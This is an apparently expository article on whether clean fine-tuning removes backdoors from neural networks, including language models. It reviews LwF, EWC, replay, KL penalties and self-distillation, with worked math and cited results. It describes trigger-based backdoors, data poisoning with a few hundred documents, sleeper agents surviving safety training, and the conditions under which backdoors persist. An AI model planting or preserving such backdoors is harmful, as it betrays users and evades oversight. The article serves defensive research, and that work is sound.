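# Learning without Forgetting and other continual-learning methods in the removal of backdoors by fine-tuning

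## Backdoors, fine-tuning and forgetting

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the network works as its user expects, so ordinary testing tends to miss the fault. The usual remedy is to train the network further on correct examples in the hope that it forgets the backdoor, as networks often forget earlier skills when they learn something new. Researchers in a separate field, continual learning, try to prevent such forgetting so that one network can learn a sequence of tasks. Their methods include Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which keeps a model's outputs close to its earlier outputs, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which keeps its weights close to their earlier values. Someone cleaning a suspect model wants it to forget the backdoor but keep its other skills,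 and these two aims may well conflict.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a detector of US traffic signs that is still the standard image example of a backdoor. Its trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on pictures without the square, against 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor. It labelled stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

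In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase and the planted behaviour can be a change in what the model writes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies one backdoor that switches the output from English to German and another that turns it into gibberish. According to Anthropic's account of the work, the trigger for gibberish was the word SUDO in angle brackets. The largest model continued the opening of a medical paper with fluent prose about drug doses, but when the trigger was added at the end, it produced random words and symbols from several languages. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers that are not odd words, such as a change of punctuation and a question in mock-Elizabethan English.

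A backdoor of the kind described here is in the model's weights, the large tables of numbers that training produces. It differs from ordinary malware, which is malicious code that can also hide in a model file and that existing scanners look for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the backdoor as a conditional instruction the model has learned, rather than a rogue program.

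Backdoors reach users by two main routes. One is poisoned data, bad examples that an attacker slips into a training set. Developers train language models on huge amounts of public web text, which anyone can add to. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training text. A hundred documents were not enough, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The other route is a downloaded model. Training from scratch is expensive, so many people start from a model published by someone else, who may have planted a backdoor in it.

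### Fine-tuning and what it forgets

Training begins with a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. For n examples, each an input x with a correct answer y, a common choice is

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y | x, θ)

where θ stands for all the weights together and p(y | x, θ) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that example; at 0.99 the loss is 0.01. The training program then computes the gradient ∇L, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers it:

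θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

The learning rate η sets the length of the step, and the program repeats the step over many batches of examples.

Fine-tuning is training that starts from a model that already works. Clean fine-tuning uses correct examples that contain no trigger, and is usually done on a small scale. In experiments on image classifiers, the standard allowance is 5% of the original training data, according to *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), an audit of how researchers score backdoor defences. For models that handle both images and text, the clean fine-tuning in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) consists of two passes over 1,000 samples.

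The loss covers only the examples in the new data, so it doesn't penalize a step that improves performance on those examples but damages an older skill. This can lead to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill when it is trained on something new. According to the survey *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) first demonstrated it, and even a little training on new data was enough to cause it in their simple networks.

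Fine-tuning still causes forgetting in modern models, though very unevenly. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on SNIPS-7, a dataset of voice-assistant commands. Its score fell from 39.3 to 0.0 on the mathematics test MATH, and on two programming tests it fell from 56.1 to 1.8 (HumanEval) and from 63.8 to 0.0 (MBPP). On twelve multiple-choice tests, its scores fell by between 4 and 17 points. When they fine-tuned the same model on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, it lost only 4 to 6 points on the mathematics and programming tests. But a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 19.9 to 0.0 on MATH after training on DROP, so the dataset alone does not explain Qwen's smaller losses.

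Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured forgetting in widely used training recipes by counting the questions a model got right before a training stage and wrong after it. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, less than they had expected from the continual-learning literature. They also note that a model that gets a question wrong after training may still have the knowledge but fail to produce it. Similarly, a backdoor that has stopped firing may still be present in the model.

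Fine-tuning can make a model forget skills, sometimes drastically, but how much it forgets depends on the model, the data and the skill in question. This is a problem for a defender trying to remove a backdoor, who cannot observe how much of it the model has forgotten.

### What the defender knows

The defender here has received a trained model and wants to use it. They hold the weights and can change them. They have a modest set of clean examples from the kind of task the model is for. They do not know whether the model has a backdoor or, if it does, what triggers it.

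Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) start from this position in *Selective Amnesia*. They call the problem blind unlearning because the treatment has to work without any information about the trigger. They argue that it is realistic to assume access to clean data, because people who download a model normally have test examples to check it with, and public benchmarks such as ImageNet come with checksums that reveal tampering. They also assume that the attacker has no further influence after handing over the model.

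Some recent papers assume that the defender knows more about the attack. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes a known trigger, so the defender can build triggered prompts and observe the results. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) considers a user who downloads a model from a public site such as Hugging Face without knowing the trigger, but it assumes that the user knows the attacker's aim, such as making the model comply with harmful requests. Both problems are easier than removing a backdoor when the trigger and the aim are unknown, and methods that solve them may not work in that case.

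### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers score a removal method with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A good method brings the attack success rate close to zero and leaves clean accuracy roughly unchanged.

An invented example shows why one number is not enough. An image classifier has ten classes and a backdoor that makes it classify any triggered image as "truck". The test set has 1,000 images without the trigger, 100 from each class, and 900 triggered images of things that are not trucks.

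| Model | Correct, of 1,000 without trigger | Clean accuracy | Labelled "truck", of 900 with trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 940 | 94.0% | 882 | 98% |
| After treatment A | 945 | 94.5% | 855 | 95% |
| After treatment B | 100 | 10.0% | 0 | 0% |
| After treatment C | 925 | 92.5% | 18 | 2% |

Treatment A has the best clean accuracy of the three but leaves the backdoor almost untouched. Treatment B has the best attack success rate, but its model answers "cat" to everything. The reader needs both columns to see that C is the best treatment. Xu and colleagues warn that a method can pass a test of attack success alone by destroying the model, as B does. In their experiments, ABL, one of the eight defences they ran, wrecked most of the nearly clean models they gave it.

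The two measures need some adapting for text. Souly and colleagues, whose backdoor makes the model switch languages, count how often it changes to German with the trigger and how often it correctly stays in English without it. Iwahana and colleagues count how many of 99 triggered harmful requests the model fails to refuse, so one request moves the rate by about one percentage point. They replace clean accuracy with a score for how helpful the model's ordinary answers are.

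The defender can measure clean accuracy but not attack success, which requires the trigger. The published attack success rates therefore come from experimenters who know the trigger, usually because they planted the backdoor themselves. In practice, the defender chooses a method based on other people's experiments, applies it, checks clean accuracy and hopes the backdoor is gone.

Even clean accuracy is hard to interpret, because a defence can lower it on a model that never had a backdoor. Xu and colleagues therefore gave each backdoored model a twin, trained by the same recipe but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor. In their main comparison, fine-tuning reduced clean accuracy by 2.10 points in the backdoored models and 0.13 points in the twins. They do not attribute the difference to removing the backdoor, since the backdoored models also started from a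 lower accuracy. Excluding ABL, the largest drop that any defence caused in the twins was 5.70 points. This drop matters because a defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may be treating one that has none.

### Forgetting one thing and keeping the rest

Clean fine-tuning sometimes works very well. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers carrying the BadNets backdoor on the public benchmark BackdoorBench, the average attack success rate fell to 1.5%, and all eleven models ended at or below 5%. In their own set-up, with the same type of backdoor and the same image dataset, fine-tuning left a rate of 37%, and only one model in eight got down to 5%. The two set-ups differ in the network and the share of poisoned data, among other things, so the comparison does not isolate a cause, but it does show that the results of clean fine-tuning can vary widely between set-ups.

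In 2017, Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor could survive retraining. They took a backdoored detector of American signs and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The new network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% when the trigger was present. For a network retrained from a clean detector, the trigger made a difference of only 2.5 points. Keeping the earlier layers frozen helped the backdoor survive, but backdoors can also persist in language models when no layers are frozen. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training weakened their German-switching backdoor only slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. Microsoft also cites earlier work by Anthropic on "sleeper agents", backdoored language models that kept their planted behaviour through several kinds of safety training.

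Zhu and colleagues argue that clean fine-tuning can fail to fully remove a backdoor because the backdoored model usually already performs well on its intended task. Its loss on clean examples is therefore small, so the gradient steps are small and the weights barely change. On this view, the model forgets little because it has little left to learn. Larger weight changes, produced for example by a higher learning rate, could disrupt the backdoor but also risk harming performance on the intended task.

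*CapTrack* (2026) sorts classical continual-learning methods into regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss, replay, which mixes old examples back into training, and limits on the network's architecture. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) designed EWC, a regularisation penalty, to slow learning on the weights that matter most to old tasks. A penalty like this might let a defender train harder and still keep the model useful.

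A preservation method may also preserve a backdoor, because its only reference for the old skills is the backdoored model, and it has no information about which behaviours are worth keeping. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, report that training methods meant to reduce forgetting also helped a backdoor persist, though that backdoor was designed to last. Preservation methods don't necessarily protect a backdoor, however. A defender's examples contain no trigger, so a method that compares old and new outputs on those examples never compares how the two models respond to the trigger.

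Two questions need to be settled. The first is when clean fine-tuning leaves a backdoor in place. The second is what happens when the defender adds a penalty on weight changes, or distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs or internal features of a teacher model. These additions might remove more of the backdoor for the same loss of clean accuracy, or they might preserve the backdoor along with everything else.

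## How methods that preserve old knowledge work

When someone fine-tunes a model, its original training data is often gone, private or too large to reuse, so methods that preserve old knowledge need a substitute. LwF uses the old model's outputs, and EWC uses its weights. Replay instead keeps some of the old data. The choice matters for backdoors because each substitute covers a different part of the old model's behavior.

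### Learning without Forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, wanted to add abilities to an image classifier without the images it had originally learned from. One of their examples is a household robot that arrives with general object recognition and has to learn the objects in its new home. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run every new image through the original network and record the probabilities it gives to the old classes.
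2. Add outputs for the new classes, with random starting weights.
3. Train only those new weights until they settle, keeping the rest of the network frozen.
4. Train all the weights together, using true labels for the new classes and the recorded probabilities for the old ones.

The original network is the reference model, the frozen earlier copy that a preservation method holds the new model close to. The full loss is

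L = λ L_old + L_new + R

L_new is the usual loss on the new labels, and R is a small penalty on large weights. The number λ sets how much the old classes count; Li and Hoiem left it at 1 in most of their experiments. L_old is a distillation loss:

L_old = −Σ p_i log q_i, with p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The z_i are the old model's logits, the raw scores it gives each possible output before they become probabilities. The q_i come from the new model's logits by the same formula. Raising the temperature T flattens the probabilities, which gives more weight to the unlikely classes, whose probabilities carry information about which classes the old model treats as similar. Li and Hoiem chose T = 2 after a search, though other reasonable ways of comparing the outputs worked almost as well.

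Suppose the old model gives three classes the logits 2, 1 and 0 for some new image. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and at temperature 2 they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Now suppose that training on the new task makes the three logits equal, so that each class gets 0.33. The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

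which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Here it is about 0.078 at temperature 2. L_old equals this divergence plus a constant, so lowering one lowers the other. Its gradient on the three new logits is about −0.087, +0.013 and +0.074. The next training step therefore raises the first logit, lowers the third and barely moves the second, which takes the model back towards its old answer.

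At temperature 1, the same drift gives a divergence of 0.27, so softening also weakens the pull. To compensate, some versions multiply the loss by T², as Michel, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains*. In the example, this raises the loss to 0.31.

A defender cleaning a suspect model usually has no new classes to add, so the labels and the old predictions apply to the same outputs. At temperature 1, the two terms together are lowest when the new probabilities equal

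q = (y + λp) / (1 + λ)

where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the first class is correct and λ is 1, the target is 0.83, 0.12 and 0.05. Ordinary fine-tuning would keep pushing the first number towards 1.

LwF directly protects only the old model's outputs on the new inputs. It requires one extra pass of the old model over the new data and slightly slows training. Its larger drawback is that it protects old knowledge poorly when the new inputs look nothing like the old ones. Li and Hoiem's results with AlexNet, an image network of the time, are now mainly of historical interest, but they show the problem clearly. In one experiment, a network that recognized scenes learned to identify bird species. In another, a network that recognized ImageNet's thousand object classes learned to read handwritten digits.

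| Method | Scenes (old) | Birds (new) | ImageNet (old) | Digits (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old network frozen | 51.7% | 22.5% | 57.1% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.3% | 35.8% | 47.0% | 99.3% |
| LwF | 47.9% | 34.8% | 49.8% | 99.3% |
| Training on old and new data | 50.2% | 36.3% | 57.0% | 99.3% |

The frozen network keeps its original accuracy, so the first row also shows the starting accuracy on the old tasks. LwF prevented more than half of the loss on scenes, but on ImageNet it still lost 7.3 points, compared with 10.1 for fine-tuning. The old network's outputs for pictures of digits contain little of the information it uses to recognize dogs and teapots.

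### Elastic weight consolidation

Another approach is to keep the weights close to their old values. The simplest version penalizes the squared distance between the new and old weights, with the same penalty strength for every weight. Li and Hoiem found that LwF did better than this. They suggest that many small changes in the weights can add up to a large change in the outputs. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried an equal penalty on a sequence of digit-recognition tasks, it reduced forgetting but constrained the network too much to learn the second task well.

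EWC makes the penalty larger for weights that mattered more to the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive it by asking which weights are most probable given the data from an old task A and a new task B. Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

The first term on the right is the new task's loss with its sign reversed. The second contains all the information about the weights that task A provides, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. EWC approximates it with a bell curve centred on θ_A, the weights learned on task A. The curve is wider for weights that task A constrains less.

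Fisher information supplies the widths. It measures how strongly a model's outputs depend on each weight:

F_i = average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)², taken at θ_A

The average runs over inputs x from the old task and answers y drawn from the model's own probabilities. The complete Fisher matrix also has an entry for every pair of weights, which for a model with 7 billion weights would mean about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight. The loss then becomes

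L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the important weights.

A small example shows the benefit of penalizing changes to important weights more heavily. Two weights both equal 1 after task A, with Fisher information 9 and 0.1, and the new task's loss is ½(θ₁ − 2)² + ½(θ₂ − 2)², which is lowest when both equal 2. With λ = 1, EWC moves the important weight to 1.10 and the unimportant one to 1.91. The new loss falls from 1 to 0.41, and the estimated damage to task A is 0.09. If both weights instead have the average penalty strength, 4.55, both move to 1.18. The new loss is then 0.67 and the estimated damage is 0.15, so the equal penalty does worse on both tasks.

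EWC and LwF are more closely related than they look. For a small change in the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the old task's inputs is approximately

KL(old‖new) ≈ ½ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

if one ignores the interactions between weights. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, accordingly describe EWC as an approximation to keeping the KL divergence small. So EWC roughly does what LwF would do if it had the old inputs, as long as the weights stay close to where they started. Take the logits 2, 1 and 0 again, at temperature 1, and a weight that simply adds to the first one. Moving it by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.0011, and the formula agrees. Moving it by 3 gives 0.62, but the formula gives 1.00.

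Fisher information can also be tiny for a weight that the model relies on. For a weight that adds directly to the logit of one answer, the Fisher information is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that answer. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The penalty for changing a very confident model's weights is therefore weak unless λ is large.

EWC protects a set of weight values in proportion to their importance on whatever data was used to compute the Fisher information. It needs old-task data once, for that computation, and stores two extra numbers for each weight. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title as the original, and confirmed that EWC forgets much less than plain training but learns new tasks slightly less efficiently.

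Protecting weights cannot separate two behaviours that depend on the same weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the Fisher information of pairs of digit tasks whose images had differently shuffled pixels. When the shuffling was extensive, the two tasks relied on different weights in the early layers but still shared weights in the layers near the output, because both used the same ten labels.

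### Replay and freezing

Replay puts old examples into the loss, so it directly protects the model's behaviour on them and on similar inputs. It requires storage, extra training time and access to the old data, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that the storage grows with the number of tasks. A defender's clean fine-tuning is close to replay of the legitimate task, since the clean examples resemble the model's original training data.

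Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation* that distillation only retains old knowledge, whereas replay also restores some of the benefit of learning from old and new data together. They trained a small network to sort clean digits into odd and even, and then to sort noisy digits into small and large. They tested it on sorting noisy digits into odd and even, which requires something from both tasks. To rule out forgetting, they stored a frozen copy of the network after each task and trained a simple classifier on the features of all the copies. The combined copies still did worse than a network that saw the data from both tasks together.

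Freezing keeps some weights fixed during training. If all the weights behind the old outputs are frozen, the old behaviour does not change. If only the early layers are frozen, their features stay the same, but later layers may use them differently. Freezing reduces the computation needed for training but lowers performance on the new task. In the bird experiment, the network with frozen features reached 22.5%, against 34.8% with LwF.

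### The KL penalty in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Old and new skills therefore share the same outputs, and the developer can compare the two models on any text. The most common preservation term is a KL penalty in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training the model writes answers to a set of prompts, a program or another model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, write the quantity to maximize as

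J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer written by the current model π_θ, and r is its reward, which in their experiments is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reference model π_ref is the model as it was before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model could represent any set of probabilities, the best one would be

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

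where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives three answers the earlier probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and only the second answer earns a reward. With β = 1, the best probabilities are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. With β = 0.2, they are 0.02, 0.98 and 0.002. In both cases the first answer remains 7.4 times as likely as the third, as in the reference model. The penalty thus preserves the relative probabilities of answers that earn the same reward.

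The KL penalty closely resembles LwF. Both compare the new model's outputs with those of a frozen copy of the old model, using only the new inputs. LwF applied to text would compare the models on answers from a fixed dataset, whereas the KL penalty compares them on answers that the new model has just written. The two also use the divergence in opposite directions. LwF uses forward KL, KL(old‖new), which is large when the new model assigns low probability to outputs that were likely under the old one. The penalty uses reverse KL, KL(new‖old), which is large when the new model produces outputs that were unlikely under the old one.

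The size of the KL divergence is some guide to how much a model has lost. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on school mathematics problems under settings that ranged from gentle to aggressive. Models that diverged further from their starting point scored lower on safety and helpfulness, though larger models lost less.

### On-policy training and self-distillation

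Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model trains on text it has just generated. Supervised fine-tuning is usually off-policy, because the text comes from people or another model. Several papers from 2025 argue that on-policy training causes less forgetting.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic game (Countdown). They compared supervised fine-tuning on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model with two reinforcement learning methods, REINFORCE and GRPO. REINFORCE is a simple classical method, while GRPO scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The table gives the gain on the target task, followed by the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is a small improvement.

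| Model and target task | Supervised | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

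The KL penalty seems to contribute little to GRPO's ability to preserve old knowledge. When Chen and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero, GRPO kept a similar balance of gains and drops everywhere except for Llama models trained on IFEval. They attribute the difference between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning to on-policy data. In their tests, supervised fine-tuning on answers from the initial model still caused severe forgetting, but using fresh answers generated at the start of each pass over the data mostly prevented it.

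*RL's Razor* offers the related explanation that, among the many ways of solving a new task, on-policy training tends to find one close to the original model in KL divergence. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The change in the weights, scaled by Fisher information as in EWC, accounted for 58%. In their language-model experiments, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

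A small network forgot even less with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning when the fine-tuning used correct labels calculated to change its outputs least, as measured by KL divergence. This suggests that closeness to the old outputs matters more than the type of training. However, Chen and colleagues report that the link between closeness and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

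Self-distillation can train a model on-policy without the reward that reinforcement learning needs, which is useful because many tasks come only with example answers. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines it as distillation in which the teacher is the same model, an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different input. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) fits this definition because its teacher is an earlier version of the model.

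*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a different input. The teacher is the model with a worked example in its prompt, and the student is the model without it. The student writes an answer, and training brings its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's at each point in that answer. On a test of choosing software tools, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of the problems without worked examples and 100% with them. The teacher also diverged less from the original model than a conventionally fine-tuned model did (0.68 against 1.26).

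When the researchers used this method to teach the model about natural disasters of 2025, it answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, against 80% after supervised fine-tuning. When trained on three skills in sequence, the model learned each new one and kept the earlier ones. The method took about 2.5 times the computation and four times as long. It also did worse than supervised fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, because that model was too weak at learning from examples in its prompt to be a good teacher.

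Two studies from September 2026 cast doubt on whether on-policy data prevents forgetting. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) carried out 1,200 training runs on two models and five tasks. They varied whether the student or the teacher generated the text, whether the teacher stayed frozen, and which direction of KL they used. The source of the text changed scores on general benchmarks by a median of less than one point. Supervised fine-tuning learned the new task best in most cases, but it lowered scores on those benchmarks by 3 to 21 points. Most self-distillation settings kept more of the old skills than supervised fine-tuning did for the same amount learned.

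Their results also bear on the frozen reference model that LwF uses. An alternative is to let the teacher follow the student a little at each step:

θ_teacher ← (1 − α) θ_teacher + α θ_student

A slowly moving teacher helped the student learn, but learning got worse when α exceeded a value that varied with the task and the model. On Qwen, the median loss in old skills was less than half a point for α values up to 0.10.

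Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, distilled larger Llama models into a 1-billion-parameter model, changing one setting at a time. At the lower of two learning rates, average performance on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, with only modest differences between on-policy and off-policy training. With forward KL, the lower rate prevented most of the forgetting, and the small model learned the new task about as well as it did at the higher rate.

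A lower learning rate can reduce forgetting but also worsen performance on the new task. In 2016, Li and Hoiem cut the rate for the shared layers to a tenth while training an ImageNet network on birds. This recovered 1.3 points on the old task but lowered performance on the new one by 2.1 points. Chen and colleagues likewise found that supervised fine-tuning at a lower rate caused less forgetting but never reached the same performance on the target task.

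There is good evidence that reinforcement learning, as people usually run it, forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, but the evidence that on-policy data is the cause is weaker. In both of the 2026 comparisons, a teacher supplied probabilities for every possible next token, which may already keep the student close to sensible behaviour whoever wrote the text. On-policy data may matter more when the alternative is training on single fixed answers, as in Chen and colleagues' supervised runs.

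### When the reference model has a backdoor

If the reference model has a backdoor, the effect depends on what each method compares or keeps fixed. Suppose a defender uses LwF with λ = 1, and one picture of a cat, correctly labeled "cat", happens to contain the trigger. The old model gives "truck" a probability of 0.99. At temperature 1, the combined target then gives "truck" about 0.50, so the distillation term pulls the model toward the planted answer and away from the correct label. On a picture without the trigger, the term preserves only the old model's ordinary answer. The KL penalty works the same way on prompts and their answers.

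EWC penalizes moving each weight away from its value in the backdoored model. If the defender computes Fisher information on clean examples, the penalty is almost zero for a weight that matters only when the trigger is present, but training on clean data also does little to change that weight. The penalty is strong for a weight that serves both the backdoor and the legitimate task. Freezing layers preserves whatever they detect, including the trigger if they respond to it, as in the traffic-sign network that Gu and colleagues retrained on Swedish signs. Replay is safe only if the stored examples are clean, and a sample from the original training set may include poisoned ones.

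Distillation can also transfer knowledge that its data doesn't appear to contain. Michel and colleagues trained teachers on several kinds of images and distilled them into a student that saw only some of those kinds. When they added images unlike anything the teachers had trained on, the student also picked up knowledge of a kind of image it had never seen. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish, and in most settings the students began to answer in Spanish without being told to. On-policy training with reverse KL largely avoided this. Neither experiment involved a backdoor, but the same mechanism applies to one, because a preservation method protects both wanted and unwanted behavior that its data or weights cover in the reference model.

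## Theory: when does training on clean data change a backdoor?

Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them changes the backdoor only as a side effect of fitting the clean data. The size of this side effect depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights and whether the model uses those weights to respond to the trigger.

### One clean training step

Let L_cl be the loss on clean examples and L_bd the backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives the planted response to triggered inputs. Write G_cl and G_bd for the gradients of the two losses at the current weights θ. A clean step changes the weights by −ηG_cl, and if the step is small,

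L_bd(θ − ηG_cl) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η G_bd · G_cl

The inner product G_bd · G_cl is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If it is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor, and if it is positive, the step strengthens the backdoor. It is close to zero when the gradients are nearly perpendicular, or when the clean gradient is very short because the model already has almost no clean loss. In both cases the step barely changes the backdoor.

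Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, turn this into a measure called gradient compatibility:

C = G_bd · G_cl / ‖G_bd‖

The projection of the clean gradient onto the backdoor gradient depends on both the angle between them and the size of the clean gradient. In three coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, each carrying an ordinary backdoor, its measured values were −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135. These are negative, so a small training step on clean data should weaken the backdoor in all three.

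There is a simple reason to expect negative values. Suppose an attacker trains a model on data of which a share α is poisoned, and continues until the combined gradient is zero:

α G_bd + (1 − α) G_cl = 0

Then G_cl = −(α/(1 − α)) G_bd, so the clean gradient points in exactly the opposite direction to the backdoor gradient, and further training on the same kind of clean data will begin to undo the backdoor. But the effect may be very weak. If 10% of the data was poisoned, the clean gradient is only a ninth as long as the backdoor gradient, which is close to zero once the model has learned the backdoor well.

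Gradient compatibility alone does not determine how long a backdoor lasts. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of a model with compatibility close to zero but different initial backdoor losses. After 3,000 steps of clean training, attack success ranged from 23% to 95% and was higher in versions with lower initial loss. Among versions with similar initial losses, attack success was generally higher when compatibility was higher. The researchers could not vary either property in complete isolation, and they caution that the gradients change during training.

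Cui and colleagues report evidence that aligned gradients help a backdoor survive. In a language model with 0.5 billion weights, they compared two triggers for the same planted response. The cosine between the clean and backdoor gradients was 0.20 for one trigger and 0.60 for the other. After clean training on a sentiment task, attack success fell from 100% to 70% for the trigger with the lower cosine and stayed at 100% for the other. The theory does not explain the fall to 70%, because a cosine of 0.20 is still positive and should predict a stronger backdoor. A likely reason is that Cui and colleagues took the gradients with respect to the model's final-layer representations of the text, and two tasks can agree there while their gradients with respect to the weights point in different directions.

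Their bound on the backdoor loss also includes a term that grows with the square of the total weight change, so alignment guarantees the backdoor's survival only when the weights change little. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which studies models that match images with text, derives a similar bound for a single clean step and likewise concludes that clean fine-tuning does not reduce attack success when the gradients are aligned and the learning rate is small enough.

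Adding LwF or EWC does not change the first step of fine-tuning, because the new model and the reference model are still identical, so both penalties are at their minimum and have zero gradient. The one-step prediction is therefore the same for plain fine-tuning, LwF and EWC, and any difference between them must arise later in training.

### What happens over a longer run

If a model has learned its backdoor perfectly, G_bd is zero and the one-step formula predicts no change in either direction. The curvature of the backdoor loss then decides what happens. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, use the next term in the expansion:

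L_bd(θ) − L_bd(θ_0) ≈ ½ (θ − θ_0)ᵀ H (θ − θ_0)

Here θ_0 is the backdoored model's weights, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to each pair of weights. Moving the weights twice as far in the same direction quadruples the increase in backdoor loss.

They tested this on image classifiers with four kinds of backdoor. They fine-tuned each classifier on all the clean data available, then measured the losses along a straight line from the old weights to the new ones and for the same distance past the new ones. At the fine-tuned weights, the backdoor loss was still low for every backdoor except BadNets. For the other three, moving slightly further along the line raised the backdoor loss substantially and reduced attack success, with little harm to the clean loss. So fine-tuning had moved these models in a useful direction, but not far enough.

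This argument suggests that keeping a model close to its old weights also protects its backdoor. But distance is only a rough guide, because the backdoor loss may hardly curve in some directions. For example, Wei and colleagues point out that scaling a layer's weights up or down can move them a long way while barely affecting the model's predictions. Their method pushes weights away from their old values, so it has to rule out such scaling.

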